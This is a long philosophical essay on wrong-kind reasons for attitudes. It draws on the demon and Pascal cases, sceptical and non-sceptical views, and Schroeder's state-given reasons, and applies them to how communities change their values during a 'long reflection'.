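# Wrong-kind reasons for adopting values: telling moral learning from motivated value change

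## The demon who rewards admiration, and the question it raises about changing one's values

In moral philosophy, a wrong-kind reason for an attitude is a consideration that counts in favour of having the attitude without showing that its object deserves it, such as a bribe for admiring someone. Philosophers first took an interest in such reasons because they pose a problem for a well-known definition of value, and most of the literature concerns single attitudes such as admiration, envy, desire or belief. The question of whether a reason is of the wrong kind also arises on a larger scale, when people change what they care about. A woman may come to value solitude because she has found out what it is like, or because she has no company and would be miserable if she went on wanting it. She gains a new value in both cases, but it is less clear that she has learned something in both.

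The best-known case involves an evil demon, which the philosopher Roger Crisp introduced in a 2000 book review. The demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You would do well to prefer the mud, but the threat doesn't make it any better. In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) changed the case so that the demon demands admiration for himself. The threat gives you a strong motive to admire him but doesn't make him admirable. They add in a note that a promise of reward would serve as well as a threat. It would also give you a motive to admire him without making him any more admirable.

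Similar cases arise in everyday life. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, also writing in 2000, described a friend who is rich, generous and touchy. If he suspects you of envying his possessions, he will stop being so generous. That is a good reason not to envy him, at least if your envy might show in your behaviour, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable. D'Arms and Jacobson point out that the same is true if you think it shabby to feel pain at a friend's good fortune. They call it a "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. Unlike in the demon's case, the object here deserves the attitude and the incentives are against it.

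### Right-kind and wrong-kind reasons

An attitude is *fitting* when its object merits it, whatever the effects of having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* similarly describes a fitting object of admiration as one that is worthy of admiration. Envying the touchy friend is imprudent, and perhaps unkind, but it is fitting. A. C. Ewing, who worked on fittingness in the 1930s and 1940s, held that when people talk about what they ought to feel, "ought" can mean either moral obligation or fittingness. An earlier version of the Stanford entry also distinguishes fittingness from prudence.

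*Right-kind reasons* for an attitude bear on whether its object merits it, and *wrong-kind reasons* do not. In *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, Gertken and Kiesewetter contrast the demon's threat with a person's generosity. Her generosity is a reason to admire her and also part of what makes her admirable. The threat doesn't make the demon any more admirable, even if it is a reason to admire him. Some philosophers deny that it is, and think it gives you only a reason to bring yourself to admire him. Reasons for belief divide in much the same way. Evidence that God exists bears on whether the belief is true, whereas Pascal's argument that believing has infinite expected benefit does not.

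Derek Parfit, writing about desires, also distinguished reasons by their source. An *object-given reason* comes from features of the thing the attitude is about, while a *state-given reason* comes from features of having the attitude, such as a reward for admiring. Gertken and Kiesewetter list Parfit and Christian Piller among the philosophers who use this distinction to explain what is wrong with wrong-kind reasons.

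It is disputed whether the distinction between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons matches the distinction between reasons that come from the object of an attitude and reasons that come from the attitude itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that any fact about an attitude can be restated as a fact about its object. If preferring the mud would spare you pain, then the mud has the property of being such that preferring it would spare you pain. They designed the demon who wants admiration for himself to block the reply that this is not a real property of the object, only a restatement of a fact about the attitude. The demon's disposition to punish is a real feature of him, so the reason to admire him comes from the object and is still of the wrong kind. There may also be mismatches in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Mark Schroeder in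 which you are deciding whether to do something and know that more information is on its way. That seems to be a right-kind reason for not yet forming an intention, but it concerns the state of intending and leaves open whether the action is worthwhile.

This problem became urgent because of *fitting-attitude* analyses of value, which go back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889. On these analyses, to be valuable is to be a fitting object of some favourable attitude. T. M. Scanlon revived the approach in 1998 with a version on which being valuable is having other properties that give people reasons to respond favourably. The approach is attractive because, if being valuable just consists in there being reasons to respond, nobody has to explain how value makes demands on us. But the demon has given you an excellent reason to favour the mud, so he seems to have made it valuable. Defenders of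 the analysis have to exclude wrong-kind reasons, and they cannot do it by admitting only the reasons that make the object valuable, because value is what they are trying to define.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's own attempt is instructive even though they ended up doubting it. A right-kind reason, they suggest, has a dual role: it justifies the attitude, and it is also the feature on account of which one has the attitude. You admire a brave woman for her bravery, which is also what justifies admiring her. You could hardly desire the mud for its own sake on account of the advantages of desiring it. Then Folke Tersman thought of a worse demon, one who wants people to admire him precisely for his determination to punish them if they don't. That determination would play both roles, and it is despicable. (Stephen Darwall doubted that anyone could really admire a demon for such a reason. Rabinowicz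 and Rønnow-Rasmussen were less sure, and thought the problem would remain so long as the case is conceivable.)

Gertken and Kiesewetter review five other proposals and judge that none has gained wide acceptance. Some philosophers now take fittingness as basic and define right-kind reasons as those that contribute to it. This deals with the demon neatly, although critics complain that they have no independent grasp of what "fitting" means. Philosophers disagree about how to define the distinction, but hardly any of them think that the demon's threat makes him worth admiring.

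### From single attitudes to values

Unlike admiration, which may be brief, *valuing* something means caring about it for its own sake in a lasting way and treating it as a source of reasons. On Scanlon's similar account, to value a thing is to take oneself to have reasons for certain positive attitudes towards it and for acting in certain ways. Someone who values a forest minds when part of it burns, gives up weekends to look after it, and counts its age as a reason against felling it. Valuing also differs from judging a thing to be good, since many people judge opera to be valuable but feel nothing for it. Elizabeth Anderson insists on this distinction. Gertken and Kiesewetter respect it too, though they use "valuing" more loosely, for any favourable attitude or positive emotion.

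Incentives to value things are common. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's realistic example is the hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake. The idea that people who pursue nothing but pleasure get less of it has been familiar since Joseph Butler's sermons of the 1720s. A hedonist who accepts this has reason, on her own view, to care about knowledge, freedom or her friends for their own sake, even though she believes that none of them is valuable in that way. But she can't care about them on the ground that doing so benefits her. To get the happiness that friendship brings, she has to care about her friend for his kindness, his humour and what they have been through together.

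A hedonist who has grown to love knowledge is harder to assess than the person facing the demon. Everyone agrees beforehand that the demon is not admirable, so the incentive is easy to spot. When someone's values change, whether the new object merits the care may itself be in dispute, and she looks back on the change with her new values. The hedonist may conclude that hedonism was false all along, and she may be right. But the happiness her love of knowledge has brought her is no evidence that hedonism is false, and she may find it hard to say how much of her new conviction rests on anything else.

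One way to approach the problem is to ask how a person came to hold the value. It is a *learned value* if she acquired it through a process that responds to whether its object deserves to be valued, and an *installed value* if the process would have produced it regardless. The same distinction applies to losing a value.

Both definitions concern the process and leave open whether the resulting value is a good one. Parents may drill a child into loyalty to a cause that happens to deserve it. If the drill would have worked equally well for a worthless cause, her loyalty is installed, and it is fitting only by accident. A process that responds to merit can also produce a mistaken value, much as an attentive witness can identify the wrong man. Two people can share a value that only one of them has learned. Many real changes presumably involve both processes, as when a person sees something true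 about an object and also finds it pleasant to see.

The definitions also leave open what merit is. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that one can read judgements about reasons for attitudes as statements of fact or as expressions of approval, and the demon is a problem either way.

Benefits can produce an installed value with or without the person's knowledge. *Deliberate self-installation* is knowingly causing oneself to hold a value because of the effects of holding it. For example, a recruit might notice that devoted employees get promoted, set out to become devoted to her firm, and succeed. In *motivated value change*, the benefits of the new value also cause the change, but the person does not recognise them as the cause. Suppose the recruit's colleague becomes just as devoted over a few years, and when friends ask him why, he talks about the quality of the firm's products. The recruit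 could explain how she became devoted, at least for as long as she remembers it, while her colleague would sincerely deny that promotion had anything to do with his devotion.

### The long reflection

The difference between learning a value and merely ending up with it would matter a great deal to a society that deliberately revised its values. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity do roughly this, in what they call the *long reflection*. Ord presented the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and explained it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. In his three-phase strategy for humanity, people first make themselves safe from catastrophes that would destroy their long-term prospects, then work out what a great future would look like, and only then build it. The second phase is the long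 reflection, and it could last as long as it needs to; MacAskill has spoken of tens of thousands of years. The argument for waiting is that some choices, above all those about what to do with the rest of the universe, may be irreversible. Critics reply that such a long pause would bring its own dangers.

Supporters expect values to change during such a period because they expect present values to contain serious mistakes. *For A Deep Reflection* argues from history that had people settled other worlds a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago they might have taken segregation. Every society that thought itself free of major moral error was wrong, so ours should not trust the same belief about itself. The essay suggests that settlers today might export factory farming and the suffering of wild animals. MacAskill similarly warned Wiblin in February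 2026 that anyone who locks in today's best guesses forever risks locking in errors that nobody can yet see.

Ord also thinks that moral change can be quick. He told Wiblin and colleagues that concern for animals and the environment was absent from common-sense morality for almost all of human history, then became central to it within a generation or so. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, was less encouraged. She said factory farming had grown even as more people came to care about it, because strong incentives kept them from doing much. Her worry was about incentives that stop people acting on their values, but incentives might also change the values themselves. A society that found its concern for animals expensive could end up caring less. Ord wants a reflection to track the truth and reach conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, but stable agreement would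 not by itself show that a society had tracked the truth.

### An illustration: three ways to stop caring about wild animals

In an invented case, a community cares about wild animals for their own sake during a long reflection. It treats their diseases and feeds them through hard winters, which takes a large share of what it produces. Some decades later, the community no longer cares about the animals. It has closed the programmes and spends the money on other things, and hardly anyone is troubled by this. The case has three versions, which differ in how the change came about.

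In version A, the community learns through long research that the animals feel nothing when they behave in ways everyone had taken for suffering. The case assumes this is true, though it need not be likely of real animals. Concern for the animals fades as the results become known.

In version B, the members correctly believe that the animals suffer as much as ever. They take a treatment that ends their concern for the animals, because life is easier without that concern. They discuss the treatment openly beforehand, and no one pretends that the animals matter less than before. This case parallels deliberate self-installation, except that the members remove a value instead of adopting one.

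Version C is a case of motivated value change in which nobody chooses to stop caring. The community goes on debating, as it is supposed to during a reflection, and no one lies or suppresses anything. But members welcome arguments that wild animals do not warrant concern and ask few questions about them, while they pick apart arguments for concern, sometimes with good objections. The burden of caring determines which arguments meet with hard questions, though no member thinks so. After some years, the case for concern looks weak to everybody.

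In version A, a fact about the animals led the community to lose a value as well as correct a belief. Its members had come to care about these animals for their own sake, and they no longer do. Someone might object that no value has changed, because the community still minds suffering and has merely found that there is less of it than it thought. Its general concern about suffering may well have survived intact, but caring about these animals for their own sake was also a value.

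The savings are the same in every version, including A, so a benefit alone cannot mark out the bad cases. Version B is closest to the demon case, since a state-given reason moved its members and they would readily admit it. Version C is harder to describe, because every argument its members accepted was about the animals, and a list of their stated reasons would contain only object-given ones, as in version A. The original demon case has no parallel to this, because the person who faces the demon knows what he is offering and why she is tempted. A visitor who asked people in A and C why they had stopped caring would hear about the animals in both places, and nobody would mention the money.

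## The view that benefits are reasons to produce an attitude, never to hold it

Some philosophers think the demon's threat is a reason to want to admire him, and to make yourself admire him if you can, but not a reason to admire him. On their view, people who call it a reason for admiration are speaking loosely. This position is called *scepticism about wrong-kind reasons* because its supporters think every supposed wrong-kind reason for an attitude is really an ordinary reason for something else. If they are right, the demon poses no problem for fitting-attitude analyses of value, because he gives nobody a reason to admire him. It would also follow that the benefits of valuing something are never a reason to value it.

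Allan Gibbard describes a courtier whose queen, Cleopatra, has ordered an unjust execution. It makes sense for the courtier to be angry with her, but his anger could do him serious harm. Gibbard concludes that it is rational for the courtier to be angry and also rational for him to want not to be. Parfit imagined knowing that someone would torture him the next day. He might spend a happier evening if he wanted the torture for its own sake, and it could be rational for him to give himself that desire, but the desire would still be irrational.

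Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen didn't share the intuitions behind this view, and they thought Gibbard and Parfit had no other argument for it. They also reasonably asked why the good effects of an attitude shouldn't be a reason to have it, if the good effects of an action are a reason to do it.

### The argument from guidance

The sceptics' best answer concerns what a person can do with a reason. Joseph Raz holds that calling a fact a reason for an action means more than that it shows some good in the action. The fact must also be able to guide someone rationally towards acting. Thomas Kelly and others have argued along these lines about attitudes, and Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *What's Wrong With the Wrong Kind of Reasons?*, set the argument out in general form. For the demon it goes:

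1. If a fact is a reason for someone to respond in a certain way, and she is able to respond in that way, then she could do so for that reason.
2. Nobody can admire the demon for the reason that admiring him pays.
3. So the fact that admiring him pays is not a reason to admire him.

Step 2 is consistent with the fact that people come to hold attitudes because those attitudes benefit them, as the recruit did when she made herself devoted to her firm. The prospect of promotion was her reason for an action, setting out to become devoted. It can explain her devotion without being her reason for it. If someone asks what she sees in the firm, "devoted employees get promoted" doesn't answer the question.

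Gertken and Kiesewetter support the point by comparing beliefs with headaches. Anna sees that a certain belief would benefit her and gives it to herself by self-hypnosis. Katie sees that a headache would benefit her and hits herself on the head with a hammer. Katie has an excellent reason to bring on the headache, but she doesn't have the headache for that reason, because people don't have headaches for reasons. Likewise, Anna has an excellent reason to bring about her belief, but she doesn't hold it for that reason. The same is true without hypnosis. Max has a stable disposition to notice which beliefs would benefit him, to regard the benefit as a reason, and then to have the belief. Harry has the same disposition for headaches, and he doesn't have his headaches for reasons either.

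Max's case could still differ from Harry's, because people can have beliefs for reasons, but not headaches. The comparison does show, however, that a reliable connection between the benefit and the belief isn't enough for Max to count as believing for the sake of the benefit. Anyone who thinks he does has to say what he has that Harry lacks, and it can't just be that Max could have believed the same thing on the evidence.

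*Where Reasons and Reasoning Come Apart* describes the claim that reasons must be able to guide people as widely accepted. Gertken and Kiesewetter add that it explains why there are reasons for beliefs and desires but none for spasms or allergic reactions, however useful a spasm might be. They consider a weaker principle that would explain this equally well, which requires only that people can give the response for some reason or other. People can admire someone for her courage, so admiration would qualify, and the demon's threat might then count as a reason for it after all. They call this principle ad hoc because they see no reason why it should matter whether some other fact can guide anyone if it doesn't matter whether the threat itself can. This objection seems less decisive than the headache example, since a defender of the weaker principle could answer that it simply separates the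 states that are open to reasons from those that aren't.

Gertken and Kiesewetter also take a possible counterexample from Schroeder. If a surprise party is waiting for you at home, that may be a reason to go home, but you could never go home for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise. Sceptics can reply that this isn't really a reason for you to go home. Or they could accept the example and limit the principle to facts that still matter once the person knows them. The limited principle would still rule out the demon's threat as a reason to admire him, because the threat is just as serious once his victim knows about it, yet she can't admire him for that reason.

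### Way on ends and means

In a 2012 article, Jonathan Way defended scepticism by arguing that it explains why supposed wrong-kind reasons pass from ends to means differently from right-kind ones. Reasons pass this way when a reason to do something gives you a reason to take a step that would help you do it. For example, if you have a reason to visit your sister, you have a reason to catch the train that goes there.

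Evidence that the butler did it is a reason to believe he did, but it is hardly a reason to take a pill that would make you believe it. The demon's threat, however, is an excellent reason to take a pill that would make you admire him. In this respect it is like a reason to bring something about. Right-kind reasons for wanting a thing also give you reason to want the means to it. If mud would soothe your skin, you have a reason to want some mud and a reason to want a bucket to fetch it in. Crisp's demon gives you no reason to want a bucket, because he demands only that you prefer the mud and will leave you alone whether or not you ever get any. This is what one would expect if his threat were only a reason to produce a state of mind.

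The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is open to rival explanations. A philosopher who believes in wrong-kind reasons can say that they spread differently because they are a different kind of reason. Scepticism is more economical, since it explains the pattern using only reasons that everybody accepts. Critics have also argued that the principle about means has counterintuitive implications, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2012) published a critical discussion of Way's article on the philosophy blog *Ethics Discussions at PEA Soup*. Way has since become more doubtful, and he and Conor McHugh now see serious problems both in solving the wrong-kind-of-reason problem and in dissolving it as the sceptics do. They prefer to treat fittingness as basic, though Cosker Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or fittingness first*, argues that their case gives no reason to do so.

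### When the reward is for the attitude itself

The demon rewards people for admiring him, but not for wanting to admire him or for trying and failing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this counts against the sceptics, because it seems odd to say that a reward for admiring him is a reason only to want or try to admire him.

Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, agrees about what the demon rewards but draws the opposite conclusion. If a feature of a thing provides a reason, the reason is for an attitude towards that thing. A pear's sweetness, for example, is a reason to want the pear. In the demon's case, your admiration has the attractive feature, because it would save you from punishment. The feature should therefore be a reason to want that admiration.

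The question about actions has a similar answer. Persson says that a reason to do something is also a reason to want, intend or try to do it, at least when you can do it. Once you decide to raise your arm, you need no further reasons to raise it. Wanting to admire someone doesn't produce admiration in this way. If the threat were a reason to admire the demon in the same sense that it is a reason to want to, then fear strong enough to produce the wish should also produce the admiration, but it doesn't.

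Persson applies this to a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's, in which a billionaire will pay you tomorrow morning if you now intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, whether or not you go on to drink it. The money gives you good reason to want the intention, but you can't form it, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. He suggests hiring a hypnotist to deceive you into thinking that the money comes only after you drink. You could then intend to drink the toxin, because you would believe you had a good reason to drink it.

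D'Arms and Jacobson found another oddity in the position. If the courtier felt everything he had reason to feel, he would be angry with the queen while vainly wishing not to be. Persson doubts that the wish would be vain. If it were strong enough, the courtier would try not to think about what the queen had done, which is a familiar way of getting rid of unwelcome feelings, and his anger would probably fade. This point is slightly uncomfortable for a sceptic, because it means that a reason to want an attitude can take effect by changing which facts a person thinks about.

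Skorupski's *Buck-Passing about Goodness* (2007) discusses a harder version of the case, which Rabinowicz put to him. This demon will punish you unless you admire a worthless violin performance, but he will also punish you if you do anything to bring the admiration about, or even want to have it. The threat can't sensibly be a reason to want the admiration, so it is unclear what it is a reason for. Skorupski answers that it is still no reason to admire the performance, because reasons to admire it depend on its qualities. Whether you have a reason to do anything else depends on whether there can be reasons to do the impossible. He is prepared to say that there may be no such reasons, only things you would have reason to do if you could.

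This reply is consistent, but Skorupski may have to say that the obvious benefit to you of admiring the performance gives you no reason for anything. People who already doubt scepticism will probably take the case as a refutation. Skorupski asks them on what principle, if the usefulness of admiring the performance were a reason to admire it, they could deny that the threat had made the performance more valuable. He also denies that his distinction is just a way to deal with demon cases. Reasons for beliefs, for feelings and for actions differ anyway, he argues, because they are reasons for different things.

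### Which reasons count for which response

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also suspect that scepticism only moves the problem. Sceptics no longer have to say which reasons for admiration are of the right kind, but they do have to say which facts are reasons to admire and which are reasons to want to admire. If they want to keep the analysis of value, they must draw this distinction without relying on the notion of value.

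Gertken and Kiesewetter reply that if this demand is fair, it applies to everyone. Whatever one thinks of the demon, one can ask why the smell of smoke is a reason to believe that there is a fire and not a reason to believe that it is Tuesday. They concede that sceptics still have to explain why there are two such different sorts of reasons, one of which is easy to mistake for reasons to have an attitude.

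Persson's own explanation uses the idea of a direct response. A fact is a *primary reason* for an attitude if a person could respond to it directly with that attitude because she sees the fact as justifying it, as premises justify a conclusion. It is a *secondary reason* if it directly supports only wanting to have the attitude. Pascal's gambler wants eternal bliss and thinks that he will get it if and only if he believes in God. He can reason from there to wanting to believe in God, but not, by any reasoning he would accept, to the conclusion that God exists. A direct response alone isn't enough to make a fact a primary reason. If you tell me that you have just had an ice cream, I may immediately want one, but your having had one isn't my reason. Persson admits that philosophers understand valid reasoning better when it ends in a belief than when it ends in a desire. For beliefs, they can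 say that true premises must lead to a true conclusion, but they have no agreed equivalent for desires.

Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, traces the problem to the usual definition of a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. In one of her cases, a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler is guilty. You are a terrible liar, so believing that he did it would save your life. It is hard to deny that this counts in favour of believing it, which makes it a reason on the usual definition. Hieronymi proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a *question*. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, while the mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did.

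Answering these questions produces different attitudes. If you conclude that the butler did it, you thereby believe it. If you conclude that it would be good to believe he did it, you have a belief about that belief, and perhaps a plan to acquire it through hypnosis, but you may still think him innocent. Hieronymi therefore counts a reason for an attitude as the right kind if it bears on the question or questions that one settles in having the attitude. For an intention to go to a party, the question is whether to go. She thinks resentment involves several questions, including whether the other person did wrong and whether the wrong still matters.

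She agrees with the sceptics' central point, that you can't believe the butler guilty for the reason that believing it will save you. You can only act for that reason to bring the belief about. She also agrees that a wrong-kind reason for one attitude can be a right-kind reason for a different attitude about the first. But she thinks that sceptics who keep the usual definition have no good way to explain why the mob's threat isn't "really" a reason to believe. Saying that the threat doesn't make the belief rational doesn't help them, because in one sense it does, and they would have to explain why that is the wrong sense.

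She is also more willing than they are to speak of wrong-kind reasons. *The Use of Reasons in Thought* (Hieronymi 2013) treats the fact that she would feel better if she believed the day would go well as a good reason of the wrong kind, about as good as a reason for taking an aspirin, and the fact that she is a Capricorn as a bad reason of the right kind. A strict sceptic would say that the prospect of feeling better is no reason for the belief. This may be partly a difference in wording, and Gertken and Kiesewetter read some passages of her earlier article as implying scepticism.

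As the Capricorn example shows, her account, like Persson's, separates right-kind reasons from wrong-kind ones but doesn't separate good reasons from bad. Someone might admire Tersman's demon because he is such a ruthlessly effective punisher. Persson calls this a primary reason for admiring him, but a bad one. So a person can use only reasons of the right kind and still come to admire something despicable.

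It is less clear how well the idea of settling a question fits *valuing*. It doesn't fit some attitudes, such as supposition, since you can suppose something for the sake of argument simply because that would be useful. If valuing were like that, the recruit could have valued her firm directly in order to be promoted. Hieronymi thinks it can't be, because an attitude people could take up at will could not express a conviction that its object was worth something. She admits that it will be slow and difficult to work out which questions someone settles in valuing a thing. A man may also settle that a forest deserves protection and still feel nothing when it burns, so her account seems to fit his treating the forest as a source of reasons better than it fits his feelings about it.

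### What follows for a change of values

On this view people can act on themselves for the sake of benefits, and sometimes they should. The hedonist who would be happier if she loved knowledge for its own sake has a good reason to spend time with scholars and hope that some of it rubs off. If her efforts succeed, she will have a new value that she had good reason to produce, but she won't have reasoned her way into it from the benefits. (Some moral theories even recommend that people stop believing them, and a sceptic would say the same there.)

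The hedonist might, however, come to love knowledge by reasoning from something other than the benefits. Persson points out that someone who wants to have a desire or belief will usually have to find other support for it. Pascal's gambler looks for evidence that God exists and tries to keep contrary evidence out of his mind. The recruit might study her firm's products until she found something to respect in them. Her reasons for valuing the firm would then be of the right kind, and might even be good. But if she was going to keep looking until she found something, and would have found something in any firm, her devotion is still an installed value. The sceptics' distinction classifies the reasons she ends up with, but doesn't show whether she searched for them honestly.

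The distinction works well for the community that stops caring about wild animals. In version A, the members learn that the animals feel nothing, which bears directly on whether the animals' apparent distress calls for concern. In concluding that it doesn't, they give up much of what their concern consisted in. Some of the feeling may take years to fade, but they can see why it should without any treatment.

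In version B, the fact that life would be easier bears on whether to get rid of the concern. The members settle that question, correctly or not, and then take the treatment. Hieronymi describes a very similar case with resentment. Resentment can do harm, which is a reason to be free of it, but nobody can forgive or excuse a person for that reason. A drug might remove the feeling, but it would not change the wrong that was done. Likewise, a member of the version B community will still say after the treatment that the animals suffer, and if asked why she no longer minds, she can only describe the treatment.

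None of this shows that the members of B were wrong to take the treatment. Taking it is an action, and there are reasons for and against it, as for any action. The savings and the relief count in its favour, and the suffering of animals that nobody will now help counts heavily against it. A sceptic could think the treatment justified in some desperate case but would still deny that anyone had learned from it that the animals didn't matter.

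The expense of caring could also legitimately influence the community's reflection. Hieronymi distinguishes a reason to make a decision from a reason to decide one way rather than another. If your spouse needs to know whether you are taking the car tomorrow, that is a reason to decide today, but not a reason to take it. Similarly, a community that spends a large share of its income on wild animals has a good reason to investigate soon whether they suffer, but the expense has no bearing on what the investigation should conclude.

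This test does not cover Version C, because none of the arguments its members accepted used the burden of caring as a premise.

The verdict on version B, at least, doesn't depend on accepting scepticism in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sceptics' claim "highly committing", and some philosophers, including Schroeder and Christopher Howard, have argued that benefits can be genuine reasons for attitudes. But even if they are right, and the savings in version B were a real reason not to care about the animals, the members stopped caring because they took a treatment, not because they reasoned from the savings. The treatment would have worked just as well on their concern for anything else.

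## The view that benefits are real reasons to hold an attitude

Other philosophers, including Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, accept that the demon's threat is a reason to admire him, and perhaps an excellent one, but say it is of the wrong kind. Christopher Howard agrees, and argued in 2016 that the way reasons pass from ends to means gives the sceptics no advantage. Andrew Reisner has gone further and challenged the idea that benefits are reasons of the wrong kind.

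The view is attractive partly because it separates the strength of a reason from its kind. Sharadin (2016), in *Reasons Wrong and Right*, imagines having two reasons to believe that a concert begins at eight. He dimly remembers that last year's concert began at eight, and criminals will torture his family unless he believes that this year's does too. The memory is a weak reason of the right kind, and the threat is a strong reason of the wrong kind.

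Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also think that Parfit misdescribed the man who would be happier if he wanted to be tortured. Parfit called the man's case "rational irrationality", a phrase that suits cases such as deterrence. A government may be safer if it is disposed to retaliate at any cost, even though retaliating would be a disaster. All the benefit comes from the disposition, so it makes sense to say that the government has a reason to have the disposition but no reason to retaliate. With the demon, the benefit comes from the admiration itself. On their view, you have a reason to want to admire him because you already have a reason to admire him. A sceptic could reply that the usefulness of admiring him is enough to explain the wish, as the usefulness of a headache was in Katie's case.

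Scepticism is harder to defend when the wrong-kind reason is a duty. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that morality may require parents to cherish their children however unworthy the children are, and not just because cherishing them does good. A sceptic can say only that these parents ought to want to cherish their children, or ought to try. That seems too weak, since a father who tried hard and felt nothing would still fail to give his child something he owed.

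Accepting these reasons doesn't make the demon any better. Suppose he forbids you to admire a brave woman. Her bravery is still a reason to admire her, though his threat outweighs it. In version B, the community took a treatment to end its concern for wild animals. A sceptic would accept only that the members may have had more reason to take the treatment. A defender of this view can add that, if the relief was great enough, they may also have had more reason to be unconcerned than to be concerned. Concern would still have been the fitting response to what the animals were going through.

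### Reasons for not making up one's mind

Anyone who accepts that benefits are reasons for attitudes needs a way to say which reasons are of the wrong kind. The demon who wants admiration for himself is a problem for the obvious answer, that wrong-kind reasons are state-given. In *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, Lang (2008) finds that two attempts to repair this answer fail. Philip Stratton-Lake argued that there is only one reason to prefer the demon's saucer of mud, and that nobody would describe it as a fact about the mud. Lang agrees that such a description is contrived, but Stratton-Lake doesn't deny that the mud has the property, so the contrived description is as true as the natural one. Jonas Olson proposed excluding every property that refers to attitudes, even implicitly. This excludes too much, because one thing that makes a person lovable may be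 that he responds to love with love.

Schroeder (2012) argues in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* that even a better formula would not help, because some state-given reasons are of the right kind.

On Schroeder's account, the marks of right-kind reasons are that people can easily hold an attitude because of them and that being aware of them affects whether the attitude is rational as an attitude of its type. For belief, they also bear on whether the belief is correct. He claims only that believing something for its benefits is much harder, not that nobody can do it, and the argument from guidance needs a stronger claim than his.

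In one of Schroeder's cases, his doctor has several times found suspicious spots on his skin, and each has turned out to be benign. The doctor finds another and sends a sample to the laboratory. Past experience suggests that this one is benign too, but it makes sense to wait for the result before concluding that it is. The fact that a result is coming is a reason to stay undecided because of the advantages of being undecided, even though it is not evidence for or against cancer. People wait for such reasons without difficulty, and it is rational for them to do so. Schroeder contrasts this with an offer of $1,000 for staying undecided about something when all the evidence is already in. Staying undecided just for the money is hard, and he would probably have to ignore some of the evidence to do it.

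Intentions work the same way. Someone with two months to choose between graduate schools has a good reason not to choose when his smoke alarm goes off, even though the alarm doesn't favour either school. But Schroeder would find it very hard to remain undecided until the last half-hour about whether to wear clothes to a lecture he was giving, even if someone offered him $1,000 to do so.

He thinks philosophers overlooked such cases because they built their theory on Pascal's wager and Kavka's toxin, which both involve reasons *for* an attitude. Evidence supports either a claim or its denial, but a person can also neither believe nor disbelieve the claim, and her reasons for this need not be evidence for either side.

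Some critics say that these are reasons for a further attitude, withholding, which has its own object. Schroeder replies with a case in which he would have good reason to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow, except that his brother will phone tonight and may say something that makes the trip pointless. If Schroeder never thinks about the trip, he isn't withholding anything, but it would still be irrational for him to form the intention before the call.

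Others divide the question into two stages, first whether to make up one's mind and then which way. This is close to Hieronymi's distinction between a reason to decide and a reason to decide one way rather than another. Schroeder had used an example similar to hers, about a shared car, to show that there can be right-kind reasons for making a decision now. He answers that even at the first stage, waiting for a laboratory result differs from waiting for $1,000. The contrast between object and attitude can't explain that difference, because being undecided is not an attitude with an object. This seems a good answer to people who rely on that contrast, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that there are two questions to settle.

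Schroeder discusses only beliefs and intentions, but the argument matters for values too. Suppose the members in version A, where research eventually showed that the animals feel nothing, had known two years in advance when the results were due. That would have been a good reason to put off judging whether the animals merited concern, although it was not evidence about the animals. The general case for postponing moral verdicts, including the case for a long reflection, also appeals to the advantages of keeping a question open, so anyone who thought that state-given reasons always corrupt would have to reject it.

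High stakes may strengthen the case for waiting. Schroeder imagines someone who believes the bank will open on Saturday but will lose his house if he is wrong. He could easily wait for more evidence for that reason, though philosophers dispute whether the stakes make waiting more epistemically rational. If they do, the irreversibility of a moral mistake could be a right-kind reason for not yet settling the question.

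But waiting is less neutral for values than for beliefs. A patient can have no opinion about his skin until the result arrives, whereas a community that already cares about wild animals must either keep feeding them in the meantime or stop. People can also misuse the prospect of better evidence as a reason to wait. A community that had suspended its programmes until the question was settled might commission one study after another because each delay saved money, and its members would truthfully say that better evidence was on its way.

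### What else could mark off the right kind

Schroeder suggests looking at what an attitude is for. An intention closes off deliberation so that people can coordinate their plans and make decisions in advance. Deciding before his brother phones would put him at a disadvantage because the intention would close off deliberation and keep him from taking the news into account. The $1,000, by contrast, has nothing in particular to do with what an intention is for.

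It is doubtful that this suggestion gives the right result for version B. Concern for wild animals was a burden because it did its ordinary job of making people mind about the animals and spend money on them. Concern that did neither would have been no burden. The burden therefore looks more like the disadvantage of deciding too early than like a bribe. Schroeder admits that the idea needs refining, since money offered for lacking an intention that does its ordinary job would still seem to be a wrong-kind reason, and he doesn't commit himself on the details. One could require the burden to show that the attitude is doing its job badly, but then one would have to say what it is to value something well.

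In earlier work, Schroeder proposed that the right-kind reasons for an attitude are the ones that everyone who has the attitude necessarily shares, just because they have it. The demon's threat fails this test even if he threatens all of humanity, since people can admire things in a world without demons. The expense in version B fails too, because someone elsewhere could care about wild animals without having to pay for them. The distress in the burden is harder to exclude. Anyone who values something is liable to distress when it is harmed, so this liability seems to be a reason against valuing that everyone who values anything shares, even though it has no bearing on whether the things they value deserve it.

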